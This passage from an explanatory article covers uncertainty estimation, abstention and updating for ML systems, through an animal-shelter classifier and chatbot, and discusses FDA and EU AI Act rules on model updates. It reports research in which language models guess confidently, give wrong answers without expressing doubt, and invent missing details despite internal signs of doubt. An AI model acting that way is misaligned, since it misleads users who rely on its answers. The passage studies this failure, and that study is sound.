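Semantic entropy cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If the model's training text contained the wrong opening date, all ten answers may give that date, and their entropy would then be zero. Sampling more answers would not help. The same problem arose with photograph D, where four networks agreed instead of ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

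High semantic entropy does not show what the system should do either. Ten good names for a black cat would score 3.32 bits, more than the opening date the model doesn't know. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Telling ambiguity from missing knowledge

Training several large language models just to see where they disagree is usually too expensive. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, therefore kept one model and varied the question. A language model writes several clarified versions, such as "When does the shelter close on weekdays?" and "When does the shelter close at weekends?", and the original model answers each one. The entropy then splits much as it does for an ensemble:

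total = disagreement between clarified versions + average entropy within each version.

Suppose the chatbot answers the weekday version with "six" 95% of the time and "four" otherwise, and the weekend version the other way round. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.714 bits come from disagreement between the versions and 0.286 bits from uncertainty within each version. The numbers are the same as for photograph C, where the 0.714 bits were epistemic. Here the versions disagree because the question is ambiguous, so Hou and colleagues count the 0.714 bits as aleatoric. A system could ask the user to clarify when this value is high.

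They tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people labeled the ambiguous questions. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was 0.717. Semantic entropy scored 0.549, barely better than chance, because it also rises when the model lacks knowledge. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the main difficulty was finding the different meanings. Many of them become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. On instructions with more obvious ambiguities, GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifications itself and the AUROC was 0.813.

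The user can also be shown the clarified versions and choose between them. In a further test, Hou and colleagues treated one of the correct answers to each ambiguous question as the one the user wanted, and checked whether the model produced it. More clarifications made this more likely, but a long list is tiresome to read.

The weakness of the split is that it treats all uncertainty left after clarification as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The question "What is a good name for a black cat?" is already clear, so nearly all the variation in its answers would count as missing knowledge, and the chatbot would search its records for a single correct answer that does not exist.

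Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 for questions with several correct answers. The method puts the model's earlier answer into the prompt and asks the question again. Seeing that answer should not change the probability of each answer if the model has learned that several are correct, but it may if the model was guessing. Suppose the chatbot gives 1987 or 1992 as the opening date with equal probability, but repeats whichever date it has just seen 90% of the time. The first answer then provides 0.531 bits of information about the second. For a question with two correct answers that stay at 50% each, it provides none, although a single answer is just as uncertain in both cases.

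This mutual information can indicate epistemic uncertainty without retraining. But this method, too, misses a consistent falsehood, because an answer that never changes cannot depend on the one before it. A chatbot might also avoid repeating a cat's name it has just seen, which would make the two answers related for a reason other than ignorance.

Both ways of splitting the uncertainty require extra model calls for every question. Hofman and colleagues include semantic entropy and input clarification in *probly*, so developers can try them without implementing them. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the system would respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, so a chatbot that can only answer or abstain may need just the total.

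### Why models guess

Even a model with a usable sign of its own uncertainty may answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They explain such errors in two stages. The first is pretraining, when the model learns to match the distribution of its training text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that

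rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so the ratio is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements on the test, at least 19.7% of its output must be false, minus δ.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no errors. False answers are not inevitable in a finished product, since a system that always output "I don't know" would give none, but such a system would match the training text very poorly.

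The second stage is the later training that makes a model useful, which developers guide with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets three right. The guessing model wins by 73 points to 70, despite giving 27 false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used benchmarks that score this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that training on human preferences can have a similar effect because people often prefer confident answers.

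Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks score answers, because they doubt that a few extra tests for false answers would outweigh all the others. Kang and colleagues used rewards for image classifiers that deduct 4 points for a wrong answer. Under those rewards, the cautious model would still score 70, but the guessing one would score −35. Answering would then raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%.

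This account of the incentive is convincing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from benchmark scores. Kirichenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, which used example answers and then preferences between answers. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The researchers suggest that such clear-cut rewards make models worse at handling uncertain questions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

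### How often models abstain or ask

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. These questions fall into six overlapping groups: nobody knows the answer, the question contains a false assumption, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The datasets also contain answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too often. The benchmark also counts asking for clarification or pointing out the false assumption as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human judgements on 88% of a sample.

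Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The share of unanswerable questions that a model abstained on ranged from nearly all on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on one medical dataset. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

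Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had targeted. The researchers had deleted necessary information from some of these questions, and the reasoning models often invented it. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

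The models' written reasoning often included doubts before a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally represent that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. The failure on these questions is at least partly in how the models respond to uncertainty, so a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions solve the underlying problem, but they are the easiest thing for a shelter with a chatbot to try first.

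A more recent experiment measured how often models ask. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the name and asked only about "this chief". Here is what happened to each form:

| Outcome | Complete question | Name or other key detail missing |
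|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models' degradation was only partly graceful. When the detail was missing, they answered a third fewer questions, which kept the number of wrong answers from rising, but the answers they gave were less reliable. The five models asked for clarification at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%.

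The wording of the answers gave users little warning of errors. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt such as "I think" or "might". These expressions appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

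These results may understate what the models can do. Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage both questions and expressions of doubt, and set reasoning to its lowest level or switched it off. They tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. They also did not ask for numerical confidence, so the experiment does not test calibration in the usual sense. Requests for clarification were also hard to score. Before the final analysis, the team corrected the ratings of 247 replies, most of which the raters had marked as wrong although the model had only asked for the missing information or declined to answer.

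Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. A few words can be enough, as in "On weekdays, we close at six", which lets somebody who plans to come on Saturday notice that the answer doesn't cover that day. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend answers that also explain which possibilities remain, why the system cannot choose between them and what information would decide it. They still prefer a calibrated number when another program will use the answer, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

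## Choosing between a fixed and an updated system

A chatbot can look up a missing fact within seconds, but a classifier that has never learned a breed cannot recognize it until someone changes the model. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the system's operators can supply and how they will know that the new version is better.

### What each kind of system needs

| | Fixed model that abstains or hands over | Model updated with labels | Model that adapts without labels |
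|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Some to set the threshold, a few more for audits | New ones for training, and separate ones for testing | None to adapt, some to check the result |
| People | Someone to take every withheld case | Labellers and engineers | Engineers who can spot a collapse |
| Computing power | One pass per input, or several for an ensemble | Retraining, usually away from the device | Training steps during use |
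| Access to the deployed system | None, until the threshold needs changing | A way to install new versions | The system must be able to change its own weights |
| Time before it helps | None | Often days or weeks | A few batches |

Dymond expects fixed systems to need less maintenance but not to function fully outside their training data. He recommends them where access is limited and the environment is unlikely to change. This is reasonable for maintenance, though a system whose environment never changes has little need to degrade gracefully. He also writes that updated systems will not lose functionality in a new environment or task. This is too optimistic, since retraining can make a network perform worse on familiar inputs, and Tent, which adapts without labels, ended some long tests performing far worse than the network it started from.

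A fixed system can also require a lot of computation to run, especially if it is an ensemble. Dymond suggests branched networks, which answer easy inputs at an early layer and use further computation only on hard ones. This could save a lot of computation, but the network's own confidence determines which inputs count as easy. If it labels a hairless cat "dog" with 99% confidence, that image would probably exit at the first branch.

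The shelter can use its prices to make a rough choice. Its well-calibrated fixed model costs 1,490 per 1,000 winter photographs, compared with 640 per 1,000 familiar ones, so an update that fully restored the old performance would save 850 per 1,000. If the labels, training and testing cost 1,700, the shelter recovers the money after 2,000 photographs. A shelter that expects only 500 before spring should leave the model alone, provided its staff can cope with the extra handovers.

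### Dymond's four situations

Dymond ends his comparison with four situations and recommends methods for each. He wrote in 2021, and later results change some of the advice.

When nobody anticipated the shift, he recommends uncertainty estimates, coarser answers, active learning and continual learning (updating a model repeatedly as new data arrive). Coarser answers work only if the new object is similar enough to familiar ones, and active and continual learning require an operator who can label it. He rules out domain adaptation and meta-learning (training a model on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly) because both need preparation for a particular target.

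Most of these methods have a weakness: they rely on the model to detect that an input is unusual. Li and colleagues showed that a network may lack the features needed to identify an object as new. If it labels the object confidently, active learning based on its uncertainty won't select that object for labeling. The shelter therefore also needs checks that don't depend on the model's confidence to catch unanticipated shifts. Test-time adaptation is a partial exception to Dymond's rule about preparation because it needs no advance knowledge of the shift, but it can only sort inputs into classes the model already has.

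If a small amount of data from the new environment exists, Dymond prefers active learning and meta-learning, because a system that only reports uncertainty might report it for everything, which is safe but useless. This preference is somewhat at odds with his warning that too little data may prevent active learning from reaching the desired performance. Later experiments support the warning, since using uncertainty to choose which examples to label often did no better than choosing them at random. Dymond also acknowledges that meta-learning needs a large amount of data beforehand. For some problems, pretrained models are now an alternative, such as tabular models that use new labelled rows without retraining.

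A few labels may also be more useful for testing the system than for retraining it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the system's answers are wrong, the shelter needs to check about 99 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. With 100 labels, it cannot both retrain the networks and test them to that standard. Using all the labels for training would be hard to justify before checking whether the existing threshold still works.

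When there is no data from the new environment, Dymond recommends uncertainty estimates, coarser answers and zero-shot classification, which relies on descriptions of the new classes. Zero-shot classification has become easier because models such as CLIP can compare a picture with any written description. Someone still has to anticipate each new class, such as "rabbit", and no one can check the threshold without pictures from the new environment. If the shelter opens a second site, the safest start is for staff to label the first few hundred photographs there while the model runs silently, so that the site has target data.

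Dymond favours updating when a new environment has plenty of unlabelled data. He suggests domain adaptation if the correct labels are the same in both places, unsupervised meta-learning, or active learning if an operator can label a selection. Later test results are a reason for more caution. In the long tests where Tent collapsed, refreshing only the normalisation statistics still improved accuracy. Fixed models can also use unlabelled data, for instance to reweight the reference photographs used to build a prediction set. The shelter should try these milder steps first, and label a random sample before it trusts a stronger method.

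### Validating a model once or many times

A fixed network always gives the same photograph the same probabilities, so a developer can test it thoroughly once and the results will stay valid for those test pictures. They may not hold for pictures the network receives later. The overconfident model's threshold, for example, let through far more errors after the shift, even though its weights had not changed.

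Updating can restore the lost function, but the old test results then describe a model no longer in use. Dymond notes that this complicates verification and validation. Overall accuracy can hide how much has changed. Suppose the old networks mislabel 50 of 1,000 test photographs and the new ones mislabel 40. All 40 could be photographs the old networks labelled correctly, perhaps of animals the staff had learned not to double-check. The networks' confidence can also change, so that the same threshold lets through a different share of errors.

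A release check for an update could run as follows:

1. Write down the limits before training, such as at most 3% errors among answers and no more than a one-point loss of accuracy on any familiar breed.
2. Freeze the candidate, then choose its temperature and threshold on labels that played no part in training.
3. Test it on other labels, in separate groups: familiar photographs, a recent random sample, dim and blurred pictures, and every kind of error found so far.
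4. Compare accuracy, calibration, coverage and the error rate among answers with those of the old version, and look through the new errors by eye.
5. Run it silently beside the old version for a week to see how many handovers it would cause.
6. Release it to part of the traffic first, and keep the old version, with its old threshold, ready to restore.

A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developers test twenty candidates on the same photographs and release the best, its score will overstate its performance, so they need to label a new random sample of photographs from time to time.

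A model that adapts after every batch cannot go through this procedure, because it would produce about 117,000 versions over the 7.5 million pictures of the longest test. The practical substitute is to validate the limits on adaptation: which layers may change, by how much, and how soon the system resets to the original network. Developers can also test the current weights on a small labelled set at every reset, which would take about 117 checks over the same test if the system reset every 1,000 batches.

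### Monitoring a fixed system

Because the network doesn't change, the shelter has to monitor for changes in the photographs and the model's answers. It can automatically track each photograph's brightness, sharpness and source, along with the share of photographs the model answers and the share it gives each label. This doesn't require knowing the correct labels, but it can miss a dangerous rise in errors. The overconfident model's coverage fell only from 80% to 70% as its error rate rose from 3% to 20%.

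Audits of confident answers close part of this gap. Each week, the shelter draws 100 photographs at random from those the model answered, including the ones at 99% confidence, and a staff member labels them without seeing the model's answers. If its target error rate is 3%, the shelter might raise an alarm at eight or more errors. At a true rate of 3%, a false alarm happens in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once in two years. If the rate jumps to 20%, the first audit after the jump is almost certain to catch it. If it rises only to 6%, the alarm goes off in about a quarter of weeks, and the chance of at least one alarm within four weeks is about 69%.

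Rare kinds of error take longer to detect. If one in 1,000 photographs the system answers is a mislabelled hairless cat, a weekly audit has about a 10% chance of including one. The staff should therefore record what each mislabelled photograph shows, because two hairless cats in six months are stronger evidence of a recurring problem than two unrelated errors.

The shelter also has to decide in advance what to do when an alarm goes off. A sensible default is to send staff all photographs of the affected kind, or all photographs if nobody can tell which kind is affected, until new labels show where to set the threshold. The shelter should also monitor the length of the staff's queue and how accurate they are, since a fixed model can overwhelm them even when it abstains correctly.

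### How US and EU rules treat updates

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That could include moving only the threshold of a fixed model. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised. Non-binding guidance explains what such a plan should contain: the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 version retains them:

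- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updating a device contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data from the same patient population or adding support for another make of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from several sites. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will communicate with users and, where applicable, monitor the device in real use.

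The FDA's policy covers both manual and automatic updates. The FDA describes automatic updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the changes they can make. It recommends that the plan state how often updates are expected and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital will receive its own. Releasing a retrained model that misses its criteria would deviate from the plan, which generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law and can lead to seizure or an injunction.

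Such a plan suits shifts that a manufacturer can foresee, such as a new scanner. The manufacturer can hardly specify and test a response to a disease nobody has described. If a change outside the plan requires a new submission, the authorised device must abstain or hand cases over in the meantime, so even a manufacturer that intends to update its model needs a good passive response.

The European Union's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical and recruitment tools. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. For systems that continue to learn in use, it also requires providers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. The article does not prescribe a particular uncertainty estimate.

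Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a continuously learning system do not require one if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This arrangement resembles the FDA's and has the same difficulty with unforeseen shifts.

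The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not rewrite these passages on fail-safe plans and continued learning. It replaced the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of these products now follow the product's assessment procedure, which includes the Act's requirements. The European Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify which duties.

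According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The transition favours fixed systems because a system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Such a system can therefore remain outside the rules while its inputs drift. The Act requires a monitoring plan for systems the rules cover, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

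### Measures that rely less on the model's own estimates

Li and colleagues observe that it has become popular to detect shifted inputs rather than build models that generalise to them. The shelter could photograph familiar animals under the night lamp and add those pictures to the training set before winter. Broader data can prevent errors, which no uncertainty estimate does. The system would still need to abstain on some inputs, because the training set will always lack something, such as a breed nobody thought to include.

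Limiting where the system operates prevents some shifts rather than preparing the system for them. For example, the shelter might accept only photographs taken in one booth with a fixed lamp, and only of animals listed on the intake form as a cat or a dog. The system then doesn't need to recognise a rabbit from its picture, as long as people fill in the form correctly. These limits reduce coverage, and they don't prevent every shift, since a cat of an unfamiliar breed would still meet all the conditions.

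Something other than the classifier has to enforce the conditions. A short program can measure brightness and sharpness or reject files from an unknown camera, and it works equally well however confident the network is. Simple checks can work surprisingly well. In the wine test, plain distance from the training data separated most red wines from white ones almost perfectly. But such checks find only the faults that somebody listed, and they may reject dim pictures of tabbies that the network would have labelled correctly. They can replace the aleatoric estimate for detecting bad pictures, but they can't determine whether a clear picture will mislead the network.

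A redundant sensor supplies information the photograph lacks. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 3% of animals and a microchip reader about 1%, with independent errors. Both are then wrong about 0.03% of animals, and they disagree on about 4%, which go to the staff. The low joint error rate depends on the errors being independent. A second camera feeding the same network would help with blur, but the network would probably give the same wrong answer for the hairless cat. If a shared cause makes both sources fail on 1% of animals, the joint error rate cannot fall below 1%, however accurate they are otherwise. A chip reader also needs a fallback, since many strays have no chip.

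### A system that abstains first and learns later

In stream-based active learning, a system consults an operator whenever it lacks confidence. Dymond thinks this may be the kind of active learning most relevant to graceful degradation and regrets that researchers have neglected it. The shelter can build a cautious version by keeping the deployed model fixed and doing all the learning elsewhere.

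Suppose 1,000 photographs arrive in a month. Brightness and camera checks stop 50, which the staff retake or label by hand. The ensemble answers 700 of the rest and passes the other 250 to the staff, who look at the animals themselves, so blur doesn't mislead them. The staff audit 100 of the 700 answers at random.

The shelter must now keep its test labels separate from its training labels. The audited answers are one seventh of all the answers, so the shelter also sets aside a random seventh of the other 300 photographs. Together these make about 143 labelled photographs that represent the whole month, which the shelter reserves for testing and setting thresholds. It can use the remaining 257 or so for training. The shelter may need several months of test labels to estimate the error rate precisely enough to judge a new version.

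If the audit finds a hairless cat labelled "dog", someone searches the stored photographs for similar animals and labels those for training. When a gap seems common enough to justify it, the engineers retrain the model on a mix of old and new examples to limit forgetting, then put the retrained model through the release check. For a medical device, the authorised plan would also need to describe this retraining already.

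Abstention in this design needs only a usable estimate of total uncertainty. The handovers provide training labels without a separate epistemic score, though one could help if staff had time to label only some of them. The random audits don't use uncertainty estimates. If the candidate model fails the check, the old model stays in service with a stricter threshold, and staff label more photographs until the next attempt.
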